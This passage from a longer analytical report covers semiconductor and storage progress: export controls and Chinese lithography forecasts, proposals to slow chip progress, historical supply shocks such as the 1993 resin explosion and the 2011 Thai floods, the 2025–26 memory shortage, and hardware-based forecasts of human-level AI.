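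These estimates also show how much got past the earlier controls. Many of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips reportedly came from TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei after 2020. Huawei's own forecasts are more optimistic than Epoch AI's. In September 2026, Huawei brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

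### When China might make its own lithography machines

China's long-run position depends on whether it can replace ASML. According to a July 2026 report, a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers roughly 130 in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The first Chinese machines, which depend on Japanese parts, will go to fabs for testing. Outsiders have not seen figures for their speed or accuracy.

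In a forecast for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Low and colleagues use ASML's history to estimate when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use. They ignore prototypes because ASML shipped its first EUV test machines 13 years before chipmakers used EUV in commercial production.

They make each forecast in two ways. The first compares whole industries. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, when Intel's group of companies started to fund it, and TSMC used EUV for 5-nanometer chips 23 years later, in 2020. China's effort began in 2015, counting from the government plan that made EUV a goal, or in 2021, counting from the start of serious work. Adding 23 years gives 2038 to 2044.

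The second method compares machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made any chips. Low and colleagues match it to the test machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5-nanometer production. The same interval counted from 2025 would put 5-nanometer production with Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2039. They apply the same method to DUV machines.

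| Chinese machine in large-scale use | Comparing industries | Comparing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometer chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometer chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges understate the uncertainty because they reflect doubts about which dates to compare, but not about whether China will take as long as ASML did. If China moved one and a half times as fast as ASML did from its present prototype, EUV would arrive in about 2033 or 2034. SMIC took two to three years to get from 14 to 7 nanometers and TSMC took three, which slightly supports assuming equal speed, but both companies could buy the same machines for that step.

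Low and colleagues give several reasons why China might be faster:

- Its engineers know which approach worked. ASML tried xenon as the source of its light before it settled on tin.
- They have former ASML employees, stolen trade secrets, and older ASML machines to take apart.
- The state's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion to spend in its current phase, with lithography as one target, and need not wait for a business case.
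- Increasingly capable AI systems could help with software, simulation and the design of experiments.

China may be ahead of the forecast's assumptions on the light source. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light. ASML's source was a tenth as strong around 2011, several years after the test machines in the comparison. But a laboratory source is only one part of a machine, and ASML's production sources now deliver about 600 watts.

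There are also reasons to expect a later date. ASML developed EUV together with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led their fields, such as Zeiss in optics. Even for DUV, Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that China's fabs use, and they have barely begun research on coatings for EUV. Chinese fabs have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's, so Chinese toolmakers have had little chance to find and fix problems in real production.

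Other forecasts vary widely around these dates. Beijing wants chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The 2030 date might refer to only a few working chips, so it could be consistent with a commercial date ten years later. A startup that recently unveiled a light source promises to commercialize it in three to five years, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China will have a viable machine within a decade. One of them suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

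The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for EUV. The DUV forecast looks less secure, because the Aishengna machine can reportedly make 7-nanometer chips with several passes. If testing succeeds and the company reaches 20 machines a year, China could meet the DUV milestone around 2030.

### Whether controls speed up China's own industry

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales only pushes Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. Members of the Dutch parliament have made a similar case to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has a financial interest in opposing restrictions, since China accounted for 41 percent of its system sales in 2024.

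Still, there is good evidence for part of the claim. Chinese companies supplied about 10 percent of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought around 2022 and 35 percent in 2025. New fab capacity must now get at least half of its equipment from domestic suppliers. A fab that can't buy the best foreign machine has to try a Chinese one, which gives the toolmaker the production experience it lacked. The shift to domestic equipment may also be hard to undo. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in the *Global Times*, quotes observers who expect Chinese companies to keep replacing foreign suppliers whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls.

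But Beijing had made chip independence a national goal in 2015, before any of these controls, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Progress has also been uneven. Chinese suppliers have more than 40 percent of the market for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films, but only 18 percent for lithography, and their lithography machines mostly serve older or less demanding uses.

The controls could speed up China's domestic EUV development and still set China back. If they brought Chinese EUV forward from 2043 to 2038, China would still have gone without it for 19 years after 2019, when it could otherwise have bought its first machine. The controls would backfire only later, if Chinese toolmakers became strong enough to compete with ASML abroad. A second supplier of EUV machines might even benefit the world frontier.

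Export controls on China have probably had little effect on the most advanced chips so far. Under the effort hypothesis, they could slow progress by reducing the sales of companies that pay for research. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year. It spends about an eighth of its revenue on research, so the loss might cut its research budget of more than $3 billion by about $80 million. Demand from AI has far outweighed such losses. China's share of ASML's sales has halved since 2024, yet in July 2026 ASML raised its revenue forecast for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion.

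### Proposals to slow the frontier itself

The governments that imposed these controls wanted their own chips to improve as fast as possible. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A few writers have proposed slowing chip progress for everyone.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern imagines a body like the UN Security Council slowing chip progress to delay brain emulation. It could withdraw subsidies from hardware research, regulate chip factories or penalize companies that go too far. He argues that this is feasible because nearly all electronics depends on a few very expensive factories, and fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing when he wrote.

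Gwern argues that moving production into many small fabs, which are harder to watch, wouldn't defeat regulation. Economies of scale in chipmaking are so large that small fabs would make chips much more expensive, and progress would still slow down, as the regulator wanted. He considers only whether such a policy could work and doesn't claim it would be right. The policy would raise the price of computing, and poorer countries would be among the worst affected. It would also slow economic growth, which leads to more deaths.

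The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a more detailed proposal in November 2025. Its draft treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ operations to train an AI system and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways to make them.

The limit on hardware research follows from the limit on training. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 80 of them would take about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations. Those chips would cost $2.4 million at $30,000 each. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, the same computing power will cost about $45,000 in ten years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller and cheaper violations unless hardware stopped improving.

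The industry is even more concentrated now than when Gwern wrote, with one maker of EUV machines and three makers of the most advanced logic chips. A handful of governments could therefore stop new nodes by law. EUV machines are too large and too dependent on their maker's engineers for anyone to run many of them in secret. Export controls have kept them out of China, a determined and wealthy country, for seven years.

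In one respect, a worldwide limit would be easier to enforce than the controls on China. Huawei got foreign dies and memory because companies elsewhere were making better ones than China could. If nobody made anything beyond an agreed node, there would be no better chips to smuggle. A country that wanted to cheat would also have to invent the next node by itself, which is much harder than repeating what ASML and TSMC have already done.

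Limits on fabs would miss much of the recent progress in AI chips, which has come from design and packaging. Huawei, for example, plans to quadruple its chips' performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970, mostly with larger packages, while its manufacturing process becomes only 20 percent denser. A treaty would also have to cover chip design, which requires only computers and software. Inspectors could count lithography machines far more easily than they could tell whether an engineer was improving an AI chip or a gaming graphics chip.

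A ban on research alone would take effect slowly, because nodes already in development would still reach the market over several years. A ban on producing new nodes would take effect immediately, but if research continued, companies could catch up quickly once the ban ended, much as chips caught up with Moore's trend after the gap of 1965 to 1968. Any lasting delay would require limits on both research and production.

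The greatest difficulty is getting governments to agree. CoCom lasted 44 years because its members feared the same opponent and gave up little trade. A worldwide limit would require the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to hold back some of their most profitable companies. China might gain at first, since SMIC could keep catching up while TSMC stopped advancing, but that would make the United States less willing to sign. The disputes over China suggest the bargaining would be hard. The Netherlands is resisting the MATCH Act over one company's sales to one country, and Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing.

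## Accidents, shortages and company failures

Accidents and company failures have set chip and storage prices back by years, but none has clearly changed the long-run pace of progress on its own. Memory prices jumped after an explosion in 1993 and were back near their old trend by the end of the decade. Hard-drive prices never returned to their earlier trend after the 2011 floods in Thailand, but drive makers were reaching a physical limit at about the same time. When Intel fell years behind schedule, TSMC took the lead.

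| Event | Immediate effect | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Resin-plant explosion, 1993 | Spot prices for memory about doubled | Prices caught up by 1999 |
| Thai floods, 2011 | Hard drives cost up to twice as much | About two years lost, then slower progress with several possible causes |
| Chip shortage, 2020–23 | Mostly older kinds of chip ran short | New nodes kept arriving |
| Memory shortage, from 2025 | Contract prices rose more than fourfold | Prices still rising in late 2026 |
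| Intel's 10-nanometer delay | Intel took five years over one node | TSMC led from 2018, with perhaps a year and a half lost |
| GlobalFoundries' exit, 2018 | One company fewer at the frontier | No visible delay |

### The resin-plant explosion of 1993

On July 4, 1993, an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made more than half the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in the plastic housings of chips. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory" (1993) reported that the blast killed one person and that the company had a month's worth of resin in stock.

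Memory prices rose long before any factory ran out. According to Tech Monitor, distributors were soon asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 early the week before. Small computer makers suffered most because they had no long-term contracts. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a newspaper report that the average spot price (the price for immediate delivery) rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks.

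The resin shortage never happened. Chipmakers found other suppliers within a week, and the *Los Angeles Times* article "Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted" later reported that Sumitomo had restarted production in time. Yet memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995. The analyst Jim Handy explains in *StorageNewsletter* that a memory shortage was already developing before the explosion made it serious. He attributes its length to other causes.

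By the end of 1999, memory prices were about where the long-run trend from 1990 would have put them, although Gwern points to a plateau from about 1993 to 1997 as a sign of lasting damage. In Flamm's index, DRAM prices fell by only 17 percent a year from the start of 1990 to the start of 1995, then by 46 percent a year until the end of 1999, an average of 33 percent a year over the decade. Bergal (2020), in a study for AI Impacts, found an average decline of 36 percent a year from 1957 to 2020 in one set of prices and 33 percent a year since 1991 in another.

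The memory industry's recovery after the explosion is the clearest case of an industry catching up, and it was possible because the explosion had not affected the technology. Memory makers kept shrinking their chips and building fabs while prices were high, and prices collapsed when the new capacity opened. The move to a two-year node cycle also lowered prices, so they might have fallen unusually fast in the late 1990s even without the earlier shortage.

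Accidents at memory fabs themselves have mostly resulted in lost output. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba flash memory fab dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab was back at full capacity in two days but lost a fifth of its production for the quarter, presumably because wafers take weeks to process and the dip ruined many that were partly finished. A 13-minute power cut at another of the company's fabs in 2019 removed about 16 percent of the world's flash output that quarter. After a fire at an SK Hynix plant in China in September 2013, the spot price of DRAM rose 18 percent by the middle of the next day, according to *DRAM stocks soar on Hynix fire* (Wang, 2013). TrendForce's *SK Hynix’s Major Fire Incident Impacts Worldwide PC DRAM Market* put the rise at 44.5 percent within two weeks.

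The Toshiba incidents are good evidence that output is fragile, but losing a fifth of a quarter's wafers doesn't delay the next node. The incidents therefore don't support Gwern's conclusion that progress is fragile.

### The Thai floods and hard drives

Hard drives store data on spinning magnetic disks rather than chips, but their cost per gigabyte also fell exponentially for decades. This trend is often called Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder of Seagate. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit factories in an area with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Western Digital restarted one flooded plant in December, but other plants stayed closed until March 2012. Hard drive shipments took until September 2012 to recover.

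Gwern had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011. A year later the same size cost $100. By August 2012, the cheapest 3-terabyte drive had come down to $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar, and he published predictions for the next two years. He assumed that prices would halve every twelve months, as he believed they had before the floods, but from a higher starting point. The third column of the table below repeats his calculation with a slower rate, based on how fast the online backup company Backblaze's own costs had fallen before the floods.

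| Date | Gwern's prediction (GB per dollar) | Prediction at Backblaze's earlier rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| March 2014 | 54 | 32 | 30 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 36 | 33 |

Gwern's last prediction was too high by a factor of 2.4. Most of the error came from the rate he assumed, though he took the misses as a sign that he had underestimated the slowdown. Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk and publishes what it pays, saw its average cost fall 45 percent between January 2009 and January 2011, from 11 cents per gigabyte to 6. That is 26 percent a year, a rate at which prices take more than two years to halve. Including the months up to September 2011, the decline was about 32 percent a year, which would give 43 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014. At either rate, the prices of 2012 to 2014 look much more like a delay followed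 by nearly normal progress than Gwern's comparison suggests.

The shortage was still inflating prices in August 2012, so part of the later fall was prices returning to normal, and the technology was improving more slowly than the fall suggests.

Backblaze's later purchases show that the decline in cost itself slowed. Its cost per gigabyte reached 4 cents in September 2011, rose as high as 6 cents, and did not return to 4 until September 2013. If the floods had only caused a two-year delay, a 26 percent annual decline from then on would have brought the cost to about 1.5 cents by January 2017, but Backblaze paid about 3 cents. From January 2015 to January 2017, the cost fell 14 percent a year, roughly half the earlier rate.

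The floods are only one candidate for the cause, because two other changes came within about a year and a half of them:

- **Mergers.** Western Digital agreed to buy Hitachi's drive business in March 2011, and Seagate agreed to buy Samsung's in April. Both deals closed within six months of the floods and left three manufacturers.
- **Recording density.** The amount of data on each square inch of disk had grown by roughly 30 to 40 percent a year in the late 2000s. Around 2010 or 2011, growth slowed to something like 10 to 15 percent.

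Growth in drive density slowed for a physical reason. A drive stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains, and fitting in more bits requires smaller grains. If a grain is too small, ordinary heat can flip its magnetization and erase the data. Materials that hold their magnetization more firmly prevent this, but the drive's recording head is too weak to write to them. Manufacturers solved this by heating each spot with a laser while writing, but drives that do so reached large-scale production only in the 2020s.

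A single price series can't separate three causes that began so close together, but comparing drives of different sizes helps. Factory damage should raise the price of every drive, but only until the factories reopen. A density limit should mainly affect the largest drives, since manufacturers then have to add disks instead of fitting more data on each one. Backblaze's records fit the density limit better. In 2011, 3-terabyte drives became cheaper per gigabyte than 2-terabyte ones within a few months of coming out. By July 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years and still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte ones. Backblaze suggested another explanation, that most buyers found 4 terabytes big enough and bought too few larger drives to bring the price down.

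The mergers probably raised prices once instead of slowing their decline year after year. Seagate's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, was about 20 percent in the financial year before the floods and about 27 percent two years later. At the same production cost, that increase makes a drive about 10 percent more expensive, but Backblaze was paying twice the price that a two-year delay would explain. A lack of research money is also an unlikely cause, because the shortage brought Seagate record profits.

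Flash memory offers a rough comparison because its makers lost no factories in the floods. According to Flamm, Korean export prices for flash fell 27 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, but only 13 percent a year over the next five years. Evidently, storage prices could start falling more slowly in that period even without a flood. Most likely, the floods delayed progress by up to two years, the mergers raised prices a little, and the density limit caused most of the lasting slowdown.

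### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

Carmakers canceled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a long slump. Meanwhile, people working at home bought more computers, and by the time car sales recovered a few months later, the foundries had promised their capacity to other customers. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Renesas fab in Japan cut production further in early 2021. The US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer of scarce chips held less than five days' supply that year, down from 40 days in 2019.

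The worst shortages were in older, cheap chips, such as the controllers that run a car's windows and brakes. Chipmakers had built few new fabs for these because they earned little on them. Among the most advanced chips, TSMC started 5-nanometer production in 2020 and 3-nanometer production at the end of 2022. That interval was about half a year longer than the previous one, but the move to 3 nanometers was also technically difficult, and there is no evidence that the shortage caused the extra months.

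The shortage may even have helped the leading companies, since TSMC could raise its prices and doubled its yearly investment between 2020 and 2022. By 2023 the memory makers had too much capacity and were losing money. The shortage tested how excess demand affects progress at the frontier. It provides little evidence about the effects of losing research or a leading fab, because the industry lost neither.

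### Memory prices during the AI build-out

The current memory shortage is much larger. Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory manufacturers for a period at a time. In October 2025, the research firm TrendForce (2025) raised its forecast for the increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices in the last quarter of that year from 8 to 13 percent to 18 to 23 percent. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised the forecast for the first quarter of 2026 to 90 to 95 percent, and its *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further increase of 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter. The increases then slowed to 13 to 18 percent in the third quarter and 10 to 15 percent in the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

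The midpoints of these forecasts, multiplied together, imply that DRAM will be almost five times as expensive at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Sales figures roughly confirm this. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by Counterpoint, another research firm, that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4 percent higher. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold in a year, though some of that increase reflects a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory.

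One benchmark memory chip, an 8-gigabit chip of an older type called DDR4, cost $27.50 in October 2026. It cost $2.90 when tracking began in June 2016, according to 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Manufacturers are phasing DDR4 out, so it has become scarcer than memory in general.

In the longer of Bergal's two sets of prices, DRAM prices had been falling by only about 15 percent a year since 2010. A 4.5-fold rise cancels more than nine years of price declines at that rate, but the technology is still advancing. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes the three big manufacturers moving to denser chips and opening new fabs. Most of the extra money goes to their profits. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) puts their expected operating income from DRAM at about $1.7 trillion for 2026 to 2028.

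AI is causing the DRAM shortage because manufacturers have moved capacity to servers and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which leaves less for other buyers. Korean makers are expected to produce at least 20 percent less DRAM for PCs in 2027 than in 2026. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the figures for total shipments, so it may describe only the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

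The shortage also reduces how much computing AI companies get for their money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50 percent. If so, their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9 percent, from 53 percent of the 2026 total to 48 percent (0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48). A price index that covers only AI processors would not include this effect.

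Forecasters expect the rise to end in 2027. In mid-November, TrendForce predicted DRAM price increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). In its main scenario, the first broad decline comes in early 2028, or a few months sooner if cloud companies cut their orders sharply, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Flash could start getting cheaper in early 2027.

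It is less clear whether prices will then return to trend, as they did in the late 1990s. An analyst at GF Securities expects DRAM to fall from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, or by 75 percent in the most extreme case, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. On TrendForce's figures, prices would peak at nearly six times their level in the third quarter of 2025. Halving would leave them almost three times as high as in that quarter, and even a 75 percent fall would leave them about 40 percent higher. A full return to trend would take a glut like that of the 1990s, when more manufacturers could overbuild. Long-term contracts may also dampen the next fall. There is some reason to doubt these forecasts, because TrendForce greatly underestimated the start of the surge.

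### Intel's delay and GlobalFoundries' exit

Intel's own plan delayed its 10-nanometer node, which the company had expected to start shipping around 2016. Intel wanted to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into each square millimeter as at 14 nanometers, instead of the usual two, without using EUV. The plan required printing the finest layers in four or more passes and introducing new metals for the wiring. Too few of the chips worked. Intel shipped one laptop processor in small numbers in 2018 and reached volume production in 2019, five years after its 14-nanometer node. Its next node was also late, arriving in 2023.

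TSMC took smaller steps. It followed its modest 10-nanometer node of 2017 with a 7-nanometer node in 2018 that was nearly as dense as Intel's 10-nanometer node was meant to be. Between 2014 and 2018, density at the frontier grew about 2.4-fold, from Intel's 37 million transistors per square millimeter to TSMC's 91 million. Doubling every two years would have given a fourfold rise, so the frontier was about a year and a half behind that pace, while Intel was about three years behind its own schedule.

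GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge chips for lack of money, not because its process had failed. It had decided to skip 10 nanometers and go straight to 7. According to Gwern, its chief executive estimated in 2017 that a fab for 7-nanometer chips would cost $10 billion to $12 billion and one for 5-nanometer chips $14 billion to $18 billion. The company's sales were about $6 billion a year. In August 2018 it ended work on 7-nanometer chips and turned to older processes that needed less investment.

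GlobalFoundries' customers were able to use other manufacturers. AMD, which had planned to use both GlobalFoundries and TSMC, moved all its 7-nanometer work to TSMC and was selling the resulting processors in 2019. IBM turned to Samsung. GlobalFoundries' exit did not visibly change the dates of later nodes, and the orders that moved to TSMC helped it pay for them.

These cases fit the prediction that rivals carry on when a leading company fails, but they don't show that progress continues regardless of effort. TSMC had the customers and the research budget to continue, and it could buy the same machines as Intel because toolmakers sell to every chipmaker. Intel had helped pay for the development of EUV, which TSMC and Samsung used in volume several years before Intel did. Intel also kept spending on research, so its delay is a poor test of the effort hypothesis.

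### What spare competitors are worth

Suppose each company has a 30 percent chance of missing a node by two years or more, and their failures are unrelated. With five companies, the chance that all of them miss is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. With three it is 2.7 percent, and with one it is 30 percent. In this simple case, going from five companies to three adds much less risk than going from three to one.

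Some problems, however, can stop every company at once. If there is also a 5 percent chance of such a problem, such as a physical limit or trouble at ASML, the chance of a general delay is 5.2 percent with five companies and 7.6 percent with three, and adding competitors cannot bring it below 5 percent. Leakage ended the rise in clock speeds at every company at about the same time, and today all three makers of the most advanced logic chips depend on a single supplier, ASML, for EUV machines.

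The calculation also assumes that the companies are equally good. If TSMC failed at its next node, the delay at the frontier would depend on how far behind Samsung and Intel were. Intel's 18A process and Samsung's 2-nanometer one are probably close enough to keep the delay to a year or two. But neither company has nearly enough capacity to serve TSMC's customers, and a new fab takes years to build, so there could be a chip shortage even if the best technology were still available.

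Qimonda, Europe's last maker of DRAM memory chips, filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and the Japanese makers and most of the Taiwanese ones later left the business. By 2011, three companies had 80 to 90 percent of DRAM sales, according to Flamm. The long-run fall in DRAM prices slowed at about the same time. Hard drive prices also began to fall more slowly when only three makers were left. In both industries the technology had also become harder to improve. That raises the cost of staying in business and drives companies out, so the slowdown may be part of the reason so few makers were left.

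A disaster in Taiwan would be a much harsher test than any of these events. The Thai drive plants reopened within about six months, and rivals elsewhere kept producing. TSMC's most advanced fabs and most of the engineers developing its next nodes are on one island, so a war or a severe earthquake could stop both its current production and its research. Samsung and Intel could keep the state of the art from regressing, but they would have to replace TSMC's research as well as its output.

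## Forecasts of AI built on hardware trends

For decades, people have forecast human-level AI by estimating how much computing it would require and extending the hardware trend to the date when someone could afford that much. Errors about hardware have mattered less to these forecasts than errors about how much computing AI requires and how fast algorithms improve. Cheaper chips now account for only about a seventh of the growth in effective compute, the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. If chips improved half as fast, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would arrive only two or three months later. The delay would be much longer if spending on AI stopped growing.

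### The method and its early record

Suppose an AI system needs C operations and a developer can afford A operations today. If the affordable amount grows by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, the wait in years is

log₁₀(C/A) / g.

Hardware trends give the growth rate, g, but nobody knows C, the computing power AI would require. Early forecasters based C on estimates of how many operations a second the human brain performs, which differed by factors of a thousand or more. When only falling hardware prices drive growth, at perhaps 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a hundredfold error in C shifts the forecast date by ten years. At one order of magnitude a year, the same error shifts it by two years.

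The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the method of forecasting AI from hardware trends to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1988 Moravec forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each forecast AGI for the late 2020s.

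| Forecast | Hardware | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Too cautious | Much too early |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | More than 100 times too high for 2019 | Late 2020s, still possible |
| Bell and Gray, 1997 | Too cautious about arithmetic, too hopeful about memory | Somewhat too early |

Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. Both arrived years early, but human-level AI did not come with them. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was 2,000 times higher, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2019. A graphics card at roughly that price was then less than a hundredth as fast as he had predicted, but his date for AI now looks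 far better than Moravec's first date.

Both men assumed a roughly fixed budget, but AI companies later spent billions of dollars on computing, which made up for hardware that fell short of Kurzweil's trend. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, but Kurzweil's date is weak evidence for it because his two large errors, about spending and hardware, partly canceled out.

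In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, the computer scientists Bell and Gray (1997) made separate forecasts for hardware and software. They thought computers would be at least 100,000 times more powerful by 2047, and 10 billion times more powerful if the 60 percent annual growth they called Moore's law continued. The industry's own roadmap implied a 450-fold increase by 2010, after which growth of 16 percent a year would be enough to reach the lower figure.

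"The Revolution Yet to Happen", a 1997 essay by Gordon Bell and Jim Gray, cited an estimate that the brain performs a thousand trillion operations a second and holds 10 terabytes of memory, and suggested that computers could match both by 2047. Nvidia's H100 reached about that speed in 2022, although in 16-bit arithmetic and with only 80 gigabytes of onboard memory. The essay also repeated the semiconductor industry roadmap's forecast of 8-gigabyte DRAM chips by 2010. Samsung's largest DRAM chip in 2023 held 4 gigabytes.

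Bell and Gray wrote that everyone foresaw a useful "speech typewriter" by 2000 and that many predicted automatic translation of speech by 2010. Dictation programs existed by 2000 but made many mistakes, and phones could translate simple conversations from about 2011. Bell admitted that his past forecasts had tended to be too optimistic about software and too conservative about hardware.

### Two later forecasts

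In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a more careful version of the method, known as the biological anchors report. It based the requirement on the computation needed to train a system comparable to the brain, not just to run one, and its median date was 2050. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series on how forecasters treat computing, describes how the report split affordable computation into three factors:

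- **Price-performance** doubles every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement.
- **Spending** on one training run rises to at most 1 percent of the largest economy's output. The most expensive published run at the time had cost about $1 million.
- **Algorithms** halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years, up to a limit of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

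Cotra's price-performance forecast did not depend heavily on smaller transistors. Cotra sketched how chips might improve 144-fold in about 20 years, with a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chip designs specialized for AI, and 8 from cheaper production and sales. Cotra considered this forecast perhaps the least informed part of the model.

The forecast has nevertheless held up well. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a 5.3-fold improvement in six years. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI has measured, the improvement is about 11-fold, twice the forecast.

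According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on spending and price-performance but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the actual figure was 200 percent. Over six years, 30 percent a year compounds to a factor of 4.8 and 200 percent a year to a factor of 729, so the forecast was about 150 times too low on algorithms.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. That may be right, but faster growth alone accounts for a large change in the forecast date. The researcher Tom Davidson later built a model that estimates the required computation in the same way but also includes AI's help with research. It first gave a date of 2040, but with updated growth rates its median falls in the late 2020s or early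 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave hardware a larger role. They asked when AI could do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would take 100,000 to a million H100s to match. By their estimate, computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and they expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. After allowing for great uncertainty about how much computing AGI needs, they gave a 16 percent chance that AGI would be cheap enough by 2043.

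The limit of two orders of magnitude in 15 years works out to 36 percent a year. The measured rate of 49 percent, if it lasted, would give 2.6 orders of magnitude, so chips are improving somewhat faster than the limit but would still not close the gap alone.

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall by a factor of 100,000 in a little over five years. This is good evidence against treating hardware as the main route to affordable AI, though it only concerns tasks that AI can already do.

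Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043 doesn't depend mainly on chips either. They multiplied ten probabilities together, and changing the 16 percent to 100 percent raises the result only to 2.5 percent. They acknowledged that this method almost always produces low odds, but thought they had avoided the usual mistakes.

### Where growth in effective compute comes from

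Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance gives 5.2, which is close to the reported growth in computation.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than hardware progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei guessed at a fourfold gain each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a threefold gain each year by dividing the fall in the price of using openly available models by the fall in hardware prices. A smaller estimate of hardware progress would therefore raise its estimate of algorithmic progress.

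The table uses the threefold figure. Orders of magnitude are convenient here because they add up where the factors themselves multiply.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5 | 0.54 | 46% |
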